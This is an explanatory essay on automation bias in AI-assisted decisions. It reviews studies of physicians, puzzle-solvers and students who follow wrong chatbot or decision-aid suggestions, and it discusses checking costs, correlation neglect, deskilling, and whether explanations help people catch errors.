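People usually decide whether to consult a chatbot, unlike a prescribing alert. Those who can leave it alone, and who know its weaknesses, might be harder to mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial that tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o along with their usual resources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

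Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group named the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases and the second group in 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

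Only three of the six recommendations contained errors, so the averages probably understate the harm on those cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the faulty ones would be about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. Physicians were misled even after completing 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

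Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people consult a chatbot and what they do with its answer. In their first study, 359 people worked on seven puzzles in a laboratory, each puzzle with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the rest, each with a short explanation.

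Participants consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Their accuracy was as follows:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles it got wrong and followed it 79.8% of the time, so they ended up with its wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles. But their accuracy on them was only 14.3 percentage points lower than that of people working alone. So in roughly a third of the cases in which people followed a wrong answer, they would have been right without the chatbot. In the other two thirds, they would probably have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. Because the 14.3 points are a net difference, this estimate assumes that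 seeing the chatbot's wrong answer led nobody to the right one.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern cognitive surrender, meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The follow rate alone can't prove a lack of scrutiny, but it is more troubling that people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, and that those who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

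In Shaw and Nave's second study, 485 people could consult the chatbot on six of the seven puzzles, and 228 of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. It didn't make people more likely to follow wrong answers. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 74.6% of the time without the limit and 72.3% with it. In the pathology experiment, time pressure also didn't make people follow wrong advice more often, though the task was different and the participants were much more expert. Shaw and Nave's third study added payment and feedback, and participants still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

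### When following without checking pays

Following an adviser without checking can be a sensible policy if the adviser is good enough, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. Their three accuracy figures allow a calculation of how good that is. A right answer from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points, from 45.8% to 71.0%. A wrong one lowered it by 14.3 points. If people behave the same way whatever the chatbot's accuracy, the gains and losses balance when

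break-even accuracy = loss when wrong / (gain when right + loss when wrong) = 14.3 / (25.2 + 14.3) = 0.36

A chatbot that is right more than about 36% of the time raises average accuracy on these puzzles. The one in the experiment was right about half the time, so people with access to it answered about 51% correctly and did better overall than people working alone.

The same formula gives much less comfortable answers for the earlier experiments:

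| Experiment | Gain when the tool was right | Loss when it was wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a chatbot | 25 points | 14 points | 36% |
| Prescribing with alerts | 43 fewer errors per 100 patients | 86 more errors per 100 patients | 67% |
| Simulated flight with an aid | 13 points | 52 points | 80% |

The prescribing figures add omission and commission errors together, and students could make both on each patient for whom the support was wrong. Much of the difference between the rows comes from how well people did alone. The flight students responded correctly to 82% of ordinary events without help, so the aid had more room to lower their accuracy than to raise it. Most people working alone got the puzzles wrong, so even a poor adviser could help them. The prescribing students' unaided accuracy fell between the two.

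This also explains why deferring makes more sense under time pressure. Among participants in Shaw and Nave's second study who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the break-even point was about 44% without a time limit and 35% with one. Haste had lowered unaided accuracy, so they had less to lose. (The calculation uses everyone's unaided accuracy as the baseline, although frequent users may differ from the rest.)

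The formula gives equal weight to mistakes the tool causes and mistakes it prevents. That is reasonable for puzzles, but not for a false reference in a published article or a dangerous prescription. If each mistake the chatbot caused were five times as bad as each one it prevented, the break-even point in the first study would rise from 36% to 74%.

Beating one's own unaided score is also a low standard, because a person who caught the tool's errors would do better. Suppose the participants had gained just as much from right answers but lost nothing to wrong ones. Their accuracy would have been 58% instead of 51% with a chatbot that was right half the time, and 68.5% instead of 67.1% with one that was right 90% of the time. Catching every error therefore adds less accuracy when the adviser is better, but a user who checks every answer still spends the full time and effort needed to verify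 it. This favours accepting the answer to low-stakes questions, though a gain of 1.4 points can easily justify the checking where a single error would have serious consequences.

### Worse than the better of the two

An organisation choosing a tool also has to consider whether a person and the AI do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision tasks and when the AI was better than the people. When the people were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone.

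Shaw and Nave's figures show how such a pattern can arise. Assuming again that people's behaviour stays constant, those with a chatbot that is right 45% of the time would score about 49%, higher than both the chatbot and the 45.8% they score alone. If the chatbot's accuracy were above about 52%, it would score higher alone than people would with its help. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, people would score only 67%, mainly because they consult it on barely more than half of the puzzles. At that accuracy, they would lose far more correct answers by under-using the chatbot than by accepting its occasional mistakes.

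Physicians have shown a similar gap. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with only conventional resources and others with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have prompted it poorly or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression.

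The second explanation would be under-reliance, which can occur alongside over-reliance. Rosbach's pathologists seemed reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted them, right or wrong, but most of the suggestions they did accept misled them. If the physicians in Goh's trial were ignoring good suggestions, advising them to trust AI less would not have helped. Both groups needed a way to tell which suggestions to accept.

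### What more accurate assistants may change

Advice was wrong far more often in these experiments than it would be from a good assistant today. Half of the supported scenarios in the prescribing experiment contained wrong alerts, and half of one group's cases in the Qazi trial contained planted errors. The radiologists in Dratsch's study received wrong suggestions for 30% of the images in the main set. The chatbot studies used GPT-4o, and newer models make fewer mistakes. None of these studies measured how often people follow wrong advice from an assistant that has been right the last hundred times.

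The rate could well be higher with a more reliable assistant. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier research in which highly accurate automation increased automation bias, leaving people less able to detect failures. Shaw and Nave's participants received no feedback in the first two studies, so they had little opportunity to learn that the chatbot was wrong half the time. Users of a reliable assistant have seen it succeed, which gives them a better reason to stop checking.

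A higher follow rate doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes overall. If an assistant is wrong 50 times in 100 and people follow 80% of its wrong answers, they adopt 40 of them. If a better assistant is wrong only five times in 100, they adopt at most five, even if they always follow it. Total harm would grow only if people consulted the better assistant much more often or used it for decisions where mistakes are more serious. Both are plausible when a tool improves, but laboratory studies with a fixed set of tasks can't detect either.

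The errors that remain in a stronger model may also be of a different kind. Atman's senior residents could recognise a risk estimate that was 40 points out. If a stronger model makes mainly mistakes that an expert would find plausible, its users will follow a larger share of them. But they would also have made more of those mistakes on their own, so the harm compared with unaided work might not rise.

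Newer assistants may also influence people before they reach a final answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial, tested a voice-based system that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient, and reported a signal of over-reliance. A wrong suggestion at that stage could lead a physician to skip the question that would have shown it was wrong. If she then reached a different wrong diagnosis, a follow rate based on her final answer would count her as having resisted the advice.

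## Why people accept a wrong suggestion

A publisher that wants its editors to accept fewer wrong suggestions needs to know why they accept them. Suppose three copy editors accept a wrong publication year from reference-checking software. Anna never opened the cited article. Ben opened it and glanced at the title page, but didn't notice that the year was different. Carla read the right year but decided that the database must be more reliable. A quicker link to the article might help Anna, but not Ben or Carla, who had already opened it.

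### The attentional model

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, traces omission and commission errors to a common cause. The user's attention shifts away from the information that would have revealed the tool's mistake. Their model runs roughly as follows:

1. The tool and the user together create a tendency to pay less attention. A good record strengthens it, and so does a user's general faith in technology.
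2. Circumstances determine how far the user gives in to it. Heavy workload and competing tasks make it more likely, although the prescribing students in Lyell's experiment made many errors with no second task at all.
3. The user skips some of the available information, or looks at it without thinking about it.
4. If the tool is right, the user saves time and loses nothing. If it is wrong, the user makes an omission or commission error.
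5. The outcome changes how much attention the user pays next time.

The last step creates a loop, because an editor who skips a check and suffers no harm learns that skipping is safe, so she skips more. The better the software is, the longer this can continue. If 2% of its suggestions are wrong, there is a two in three chance that 20 in a row will be correct. An error makes her more careful only if she finds out about it, and if she has stopped checking, she may never learn that a wrong year went to print.

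### Three routes to a commission error

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people looked at before they accepted a wrong diagnosis. In the first of two experiments, 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, diagnosing its faults and ordering repairs. They had to click on a gauge or graph to see it for ten seconds, which let the computer log everything they opened. Fourteen students worked without an aid, and the other 42 had one that proposed a diagnosis for each fault. The researchers warned those 42 that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

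Eighteen of the 42 students who had the aid (43%) accepted its wrong diagnosis, while one of the 14 who worked without it (7%) misdiagnosed the same fault. The aid therefore caused most of these errors. Seven of the 18 had skipped some of the information they needed to test the diagnosis. The other 11 had opened all of it, and it plainly contradicted the aid's diagnosis.

In the log, students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who missed it spent about as long as usual.

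In the second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

- Six had not checked everything they needed to.
- Four had opened every necessary reading but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was in fact much lower.
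- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway. He could give no clear reason.

Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked. Manzey and colleagues compare the failure to take in a reading to inattentional blindness, in which people look at something and don't see it. However, the students were questioned after they had decided, so their answers can't fully distinguish a student who never registered the low flow from one who registered it but later remembered what the aid had led him to expect.

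Of the 29 errors across both experiments, 13 came after an incomplete check and 16 after a complete one. That is too few errors to show how common each kind is elsewhere. In earlier studies by the same group, most people who followed a wrong diagnosis had not checked it properly.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people don't consult evidence that contradicts the tool, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the tool anyway. Anna's error is the weak kind and Carla's is the strong kind. Ben's fits neither well, because he consulted the evidence but never took it in. A publisher using only these two categories could easily mistake his inattention for deference.

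A log of user behaviour can separate the three routes, at least in part:

| Route | What the log would show | What the user could report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Not checking | Some of the necessary evidence never opened | Nothing about the evidence she didn't open |
| Looking without taking it in | All the necessary evidence opened, for about the usual time | A wrong or incomplete account of it |
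| Discounting contrary evidence | All the necessary evidence opened, probably for longer than usual | An accurate account of the contradiction |

The longer time for discounting is inferred from the students who noticed the contradiction, because only one student clearly discounted it. For reference checking, the publisher would first have to define which evidence an editor needs to see, since she could open an article without reaching the page that gives its publication date. The publisher would also have to compare the time she spends there with a baseline, such as her own average on correct suggestions. Time is still only a hint, so soon after editors accept a few of the seeded errors, the publisher should ask them what they saw.

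An editor like Anna needs an easier way to check suggestions or a stronger reason to check them. Ben might do better if the software made him type the year he saw in the article before continuing. Carla misjudges the database, so she needs to know where its dates come from and how often they are wrong.

### Whether error-free use lowers checking

The second experiment also tested the loop. Half the students met the final wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and half after 20. Within each half, some had also seen the aid fail once at the very start. Each cell of the table covers 22 students:

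| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 accepted the wrong diagnosis | 3 accepted it |
| One earlier failure | 0 accepted it | 2 accepted it |

Seeing a single early failure made students less likely to accept the final wrong diagnosis. Only two of the 44 students who had seen one accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. In the longer sessions, students who had seen a failure also checked more of the necessary information, 97.4% compared with 92.0%.

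The effect of a good record was much weaker. Students' trust in the aid rose as it kept working, but their checking of necessary information didn't fall significantly, and the longer run of correct diagnoses didn't lead to more errors. In the first experiment, students cut back only on readings that were useful but not essential. The loop may need more time to develop, because the longest session lasted about two hours and people use tools at work for months or years. The students also learned about mistakes quickly, since a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair order, while an editor gets no such signal.

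### Checking as a cost decision

Skipping a check can be reasonable. If the only aim is to save time, a check is worthwhile when

error probability × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > verification cost

Checking whether a suggestion is right takes time and effort, and can take longer than it saves. Suppose that correcting a wrong reference after publication takes 60 minutes, and that an editor's check takes four minutes and catches 80% of errors. If 5% of the software's suggestions are wrong, each check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes, which is less than the four minutes it takes. If 10% are wrong, each check saves 4.8 minutes. The break-even error rate is 4 / (0.8 × 60), or 8.3%.

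An editor has good reason to stop checking every suggestion when their software's error rate falls from 10% to 5%. At 1%, a check is worth making only if it takes less than half a minute, which is why much of the research on remedies is about making checks faster.

The students in Manzey's first experiment behaved partly as the formula predicts. They gathered 97.6% of the necessary information when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system. Those with the most automated aid, which carried out the repair itself, cut back most on the checks that required intervention. The 11 students who opened everything and still accepted the wrong diagnosis don't fit the formula so well, because they spent the time checking and didn't benefit. If this kind of inattention lowers an editor's catch rate from 80% to 40%, the break-even error rate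 doubles to 16.7%, and making her check more often would mostly waste her time.

The formula also leaves out who bears the loss. Suppose that of the 60 minutes, ten fall on the editor and 50 on the author and the production staff. At a 10% error rate, a four-minute check saves the editor only 0.8 minutes on average, but saves everyone combined 4.8. If she considers only her own time, she will skip the check, even if she judges the software correctly. Showing her its error rate would not change her mind. The publisher would have to give her time for checking or make her answerable for mistakes.

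Knowing which kinds of suggestions a tool gets wrong can be more useful than knowing its average error rate, which can hide cases where checking is clearly worthwhile. Suppose the software is wrong on 17% of suggestions about authors' names, which make up a quarter of the total, and on 1% of the others. The average is 5%, so an editor who relied on it would check nothing. But checking a name takes 4 minutes and saves 8.2 on average. In 100 suggestions, checking the 25 about names would take 100 minutes and save about 204.

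Users also rarely know the error rate and can't learn it without sometimes checking, so an occasional check may be worth making even if it takes more time than it saves. But a careless check can lead someone to reject a correct suggestion, which the formula ignores. Adding up minutes also makes little sense when a patient could die.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

In most of the experiments described so far, people had to decide one way or the other. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants decline to answer. Across five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that were unlikely to appear in a language model's training text, and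 the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong. Only some participants could see its answers. In three of the experiments, some participants also earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

The table gives the share of questions on which participants declined to answer:

| Experiment | No payment, no AI | No payment, AI | Payment, no AI | Payment, AI |
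|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the payment at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Showing the AI's answer automatically had about the same effect as letting people request it. Access to the AI also made people more confident. In experiment 2, unpaid participants' average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

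Without the AI or payment, participants in experiment 3 were right on 28% of questions, declined 32% and were wrong on 40%. With the AI, they were right on 11%, declined 2% and were wrong on 87%. Of the 47-point rise in wrong answers, 30 points correspond to questions that people would have declined and 17 to questions they would have got right. A measure that counts only changes from right to wrong would therefore miss almost two thirds of the harm. Someone testing a tool should let users decline to answer and should record how often they do.

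Payment helped only partly. In experiment 3, it reduced the average number of questions on which people asked for advice, from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and raised the share of right answers with the AI from 11% to 16%. Paid participants with the AI were still wrong on about 76% of questions. Under the payment rule, they would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions. Participants without the AI would have lost three cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

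Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants may not have known that. People who mostly ask chatbots questions that chatbots can answer could reasonably have expected this one to know the colour of a football shirt. Payment gives no information about whether the AI is right, so people who believed it was reliable would have had little reason to respond to the payment. The experiments therefore show how strongly people defer to an answer they can't easily judge, but not whether they would defer as much if they knew the error rate.

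The cause is still unknown. The researchers suggest that people may trust the AI, that having an answer available may make it feel easier to commit to one, or that fluent wording may suppress doubt. They didn't record whether participants checked the answers elsewhere. In an interview for IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, Capraro said the behaviour looked more like outsourcing a judgement than weighing a second opinion. The work had not been peer reviewed at the time, and all the questions were of one kind. Newer models do better on them. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often got the others right.

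### Counting the same evidence twice

Advice can also mislead when it agrees with the user. Suppose an editor believes an article appeared in 1998 because a later book gives that year, and the software gives the same year because its database took the date from that book. She seems to have two sources, but both dates come from the one book. Treating overlapping evidence like this as independent is called correlation neglect.

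Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a paper from MIT and Northwestern University, built a mathematical model of the problem. Each side has a set of clues about a yes-or-no question, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Evidence takes the form of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the answer is yes, because independent pieces of evidence in this form simply add up. If the two sides are equally well informed, a rational person gives each side's log-odds this weight before adding them:

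weight = 1 / (1 + λ)

With no overlap, she adds the two in full. With complete overlap, she gives each a weight of one half, so that hearing her own evidence again changes nothing. If her evidence and the AI's each favour 1998 by four to one, the right conclusion depends heavily on λ:

| Overlap | Combined odds for 1998 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Half | 6.3 to 1 | 86% |
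| Complete | 4 to 1 | 80% |

A person who neglects the overlap will be 94% sure in all three cases. She gives the same answer as a rational person but is less likely to look for more evidence.

Neglect can also lower accuracy slightly, though the false confidence is probably the larger danger. Suppose a person who is right 80% of the time consults an AI that is right 69% of the time and has only clues that she already has. The AI adds nothing, so she should ignore it. If she treats it as independent and trusts it fully, the paper's formula gives her an accuracy of 78.6%. No other AI with only clues she already has would lower her accuracy further, as long as she trusts it no more than its evidence deserves.

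There is little direct evidence that users of AI make this mistake. Kong and colleagues applied their model to data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. The main problem the researchers found was under-reliance, as people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Correcting this would have raised accuracy by another 2.6 points with GPT-4o and by almost nothing with the weaker Llama. The overlap in the data was small, so the researchers could not estimate very precisely how well people allowed for it.

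Schemmer's two ratios leave out cases of initial agreement, so they can't detect this double counting. A tester would have to record confidence before and after the advice and vary the tool's source. If editors became just as sure when the software used the book they had already read as when it used the publisher's records, they would be counting the same evidence twice. A remedy for Anna or Ben would do little for these editors, since checking the answer against the same book would only confirm the error again. A chatbot can create a similar problem when a user puts her own argument into the question and gets it back in better prose.

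### Losing the skill to check

A person may also accept a wrong suggestion because she can no longer tell that it is wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice, yet leaves them to step in when it fails. The same argument applies to checking. If an editor becomes worse at spotting errors because she rarely reads reference lists closely, her catch rate falls. A fall from 80% to 50% would raise the break-even error rate in the earlier example from 8.3% to 13.3%. Checking would then be worthwhile less often, so she would get even less practice.

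Manzey and colleagues found only limited signs of this. After three 40-minute blocks with the aid, students went back to working alone. Those whose aid had carried out repairs became slightly worse at controlling the system by hand, while the other aided students improved. None of the aided groups became worse at diagnosing faults. They had kept checking over 90% of the necessary information, so they were still practising diagnosis even though the aid did it for them.

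A longer study at MIT suggests that the skill of judging information may be more fragile. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that 67 people spent four weeks judging whether news headlines and images were genuine, sometimes with an assistant based on GPT-4o. The assistant improved their accuracy by 21%, but by the last week their unaided results had fallen by 15.3%. About a quarter of the participants believed they were getting better. Boredom or harder items could also have caused the decline, and only a comparison with people who never had the assistant could rule this out.

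The best-known evidence from professional work is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, which found that doctors working without AI detected fewer precancerous growths after their clinics introduced it than before. Critics objected that the study was an observational comparison of two periods. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between them, so the study can't establish that using AI caused the decline. It is still a good reason for hospitals to adopt the periodic unaided tests that Di Santi and Florida propose, and to start them before introducing a tool. If an editor's score falls on such a test, she needs practice, and a link to the source will help her less than it would help Anna.

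### The heuristic and over-trust accounts

Researchers offer two broad explanations for automation bias. One is that people use the tool's answer as a shortcut because thinking takes effort (the heuristic account). The other is that they believe the tool is better than it is (the over-trust account). In terms of the checking formula, people who over-trust the tool underestimate the probability of an error, while people who use it as a shortcut give too much weight to the effort of checking or never consider whether to check.

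Over-trust can't fully explain why people accept wrong suggestions. Students in Skitka's study followed most of their aid's wrong directives even though they underestimated its accuracy. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a case from the 2003 Iraq War in which Patriot missile crews fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The crews followed the system's classification of the targets even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

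People's trust in an aid can also change without a change in how much they check it. After an early failure, trust among the students in Manzey's study fell sharply, then slowly recovered as the aid worked well again, but they went on checking nearly everything. A researcher who relied only on a trust questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the students were becoming less careful.

Beliefs about computers matter more when checking is easy. In a 2000 paper that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, Skitka and colleagues found only a weak relationship between believing that computers make better decisions and making commission errors. In their earlier work, all the relevant information was easy to reach, and such beliefs strongly predicted whether people followed directives that contradicted that information. A person who follows the tool when contrary evidence is in plain view has probably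 decided to believe the tool, but when the evidence takes effort to find, many people never compare it with the tool's suggestion. The heuristic account therefore fits most of the errors in these experiments better, while over-trust best explains a user like Carla, who sees the contradiction and sides with the tool.

A publisher can find out which explanation applies by asking its editors to estimate the software's error rate for different kinds of suggestion. If they guess 1% and the true rate is 10%, they need accurate information about the software's failures. If they guess 10% and still don't check the suggestions, telling them the rate is unlikely to help.

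## Whether explanations and displayed evidence help

Designers often expect people to catch more of a tool's errors if they can see the reasons for its suggestions. Suppose the reference-checking software showed editors why it marked a year as wrong. Anna, who never opens the article, would at least have an explanation to judge, and Carla, who sides with the database, might notice that the reason was weak. A sound explanation should lead an editor to accept the suggestion, and a poor one should make her doubt it.

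Early studies seemed to confirm this, because people who saw an AI's explanations made better decisions than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people judged 51% of hotel reviews correctly without help and 75% with help from an AI that gave explanations, while the AI alone judged 87% correctly. So the explanations may have helped only by making people follow the AI more often.

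### Explanations that persuade

Bansal's team therefore tested explanations from an AI that was about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and analysed results from about 100 in each condition. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same with 50 book reviews, and some answered 20 questions from a preparation book for the American law school admission test. The AI, based on a 2019 language model, was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. In pilot tests, people working alone had scored 85 to 87% on the reviews and 67% on the law questions.

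One group in each task worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the software highlighted the words that had counted most towards its answer. It couldn't produce reasonable explanations for the law questions, so a researcher wrote a short argument for the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlighted words. The AI improved scores, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

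On the beer reviews, as on the law questions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out in the averages. A reason for a wrong answer can look as good as a reason for a right one. Suppose a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint. If the software calls it positive and highlights the opening, a hurried reader may never reach the complaint.

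The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanations did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of these errors were on reviews that people working alone judged correctly, and people learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and began to discount it. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants on the book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the law questions.

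The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence in its suggestion was low. People then agreed with these suggestions less often, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. Having a person choose the highlighted phrases made no significant difference to accuracy either, but on the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the human-chosen phrases found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A publisher that asked its editors which of the two designs they preferred would therefore learn little about which one helped them catch errors.

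Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. In the same sample of comments, only 17 participants said they did, while 29 said the explanations helped them skim the text.

### Transparency and trust

In a 2026 experiment, *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing an AI's answer, and 102 of them also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers had altered some of the AI's input data so that its answers were wrong half the time. After seeing the AI's answers, participants changed an average of 1.0 answers from right to wrong and 0.6 from wrong to right, so the advice made them less accurate overall.

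After the 12 decisions, participants rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning (its transparency), how competent it was and how responsible it was for the outcome. People who found the AI more transparent also rated it more competent and more responsible, and people who gave it those higher ratings made more harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one. Among people who rated the AI equally competent and equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. In the paper's statistical model, the association between transparency and harmful switches is the sum of 0.21 through perceived competence, 0.22 through perceived responsibility and −0.26 directly. The total is 0.17, so greater transparency went with slightly more harmful switches overall.

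Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can increase over-reliance, but their design doesn't establish this. They randomly assigned the explanations but only measured how transparent the AI seemed to participants. People who already liked the AI may have rated it as both clear and competent. Participants also gave their ratings after making their decisions, so following the AI could have improved their opinion of it. The direct comparison between people who saw explanations and people who didn't shows a much weaker link. Seeing explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with harmful switches, about 1% of the variation, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200.

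The experiment is stronger evidence that trust and harmful switching are correlated than that explanations cause either. Still, a list of influential features gives a user little to check. For example, learning that a car's age lowered the AI's estimate doesn't tell the user what the car is worth.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation can also make an error easier to find. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path to it. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone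 who traced it could find the mistake.

The researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the form of the explanation and the reward for a right answer:

| What varied | Comparison | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (340 people) | Highlighted path or exit alone, in mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares | No clear difference |
| Difficulty (same study) | Highlighted path or exit alone, in mazes of 50 × 50 squares | Lower with the path |
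| Form (340 people, half from the first study) | Highlighted path or written directions, in the two larger sizes | Lower with the highlighted path |
| Reward (114 people) | 50 cents or 1 cent for each right answer, in the largest mazes | Lower with 50 cents |

A person can solve a small maze almost at a glance, so a highlighted path helps very little. In the largest mazes, finding the way out is slow, but following the highlighted path until it hits a wall is still fairly quick. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", described the same path, but people had to match each word to a step in the maze, and over-reliance was no lower than with the suggested exit alone. Because the highlighted path and the written directions contained the same steps, the benefit came from how easily people could use the information.

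Higher pay reduced over-reliance whether or not people saw the path. In the statistical model, adding the path had more than twice the effect of multiplying the reward by 50. In another study, 76 people could give up part of their pay to see an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. People seem to value an explanation roughly according to the effort it saves them.

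The researchers also tested how far over-reliance could fall. They turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. Each person saw only about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate could be several per cent. More importantly, software can colour an error only if it can detect it, and a tool that could detect its own errors would normally correct them. The result is good evidence that people reject mistakes they can plainly see, but it doesn't show how to make real mistakes visible.

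Mazes also have a single correct answer, and the highlighted paths always showed exactly where the simulated AI had gone wrong. An LLM's explanation, by contrast, may show no sign of the model's mistake.

### The verifiability argument

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. On this view, it matters little whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer. An editor checking a date needs to know whether the date is right, although an engineer looking for faults in the model may also need to know how the AI produced it.

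The argument draws on computer science problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Suppose someone has to colour every point on a network with one of three colours so that no two connected points match. The number of possible colourings grows exponentially with the size of the network, so finding one that works can take a very long time. Checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each connection once. If an AI does the search and shows the finished colouring, the user can quickly check it.

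The argument fits factual questions that a trusted source can answer. If the reference checker proposes 1998 and displays the article's title page, an editor can check the year by reading one line. The argument doesn't fit predictions of whether a defendant will be re-arrested, because the software can show that it gave most weight to earlier arrests, but nothing it highlights in the file can confirm a future one.

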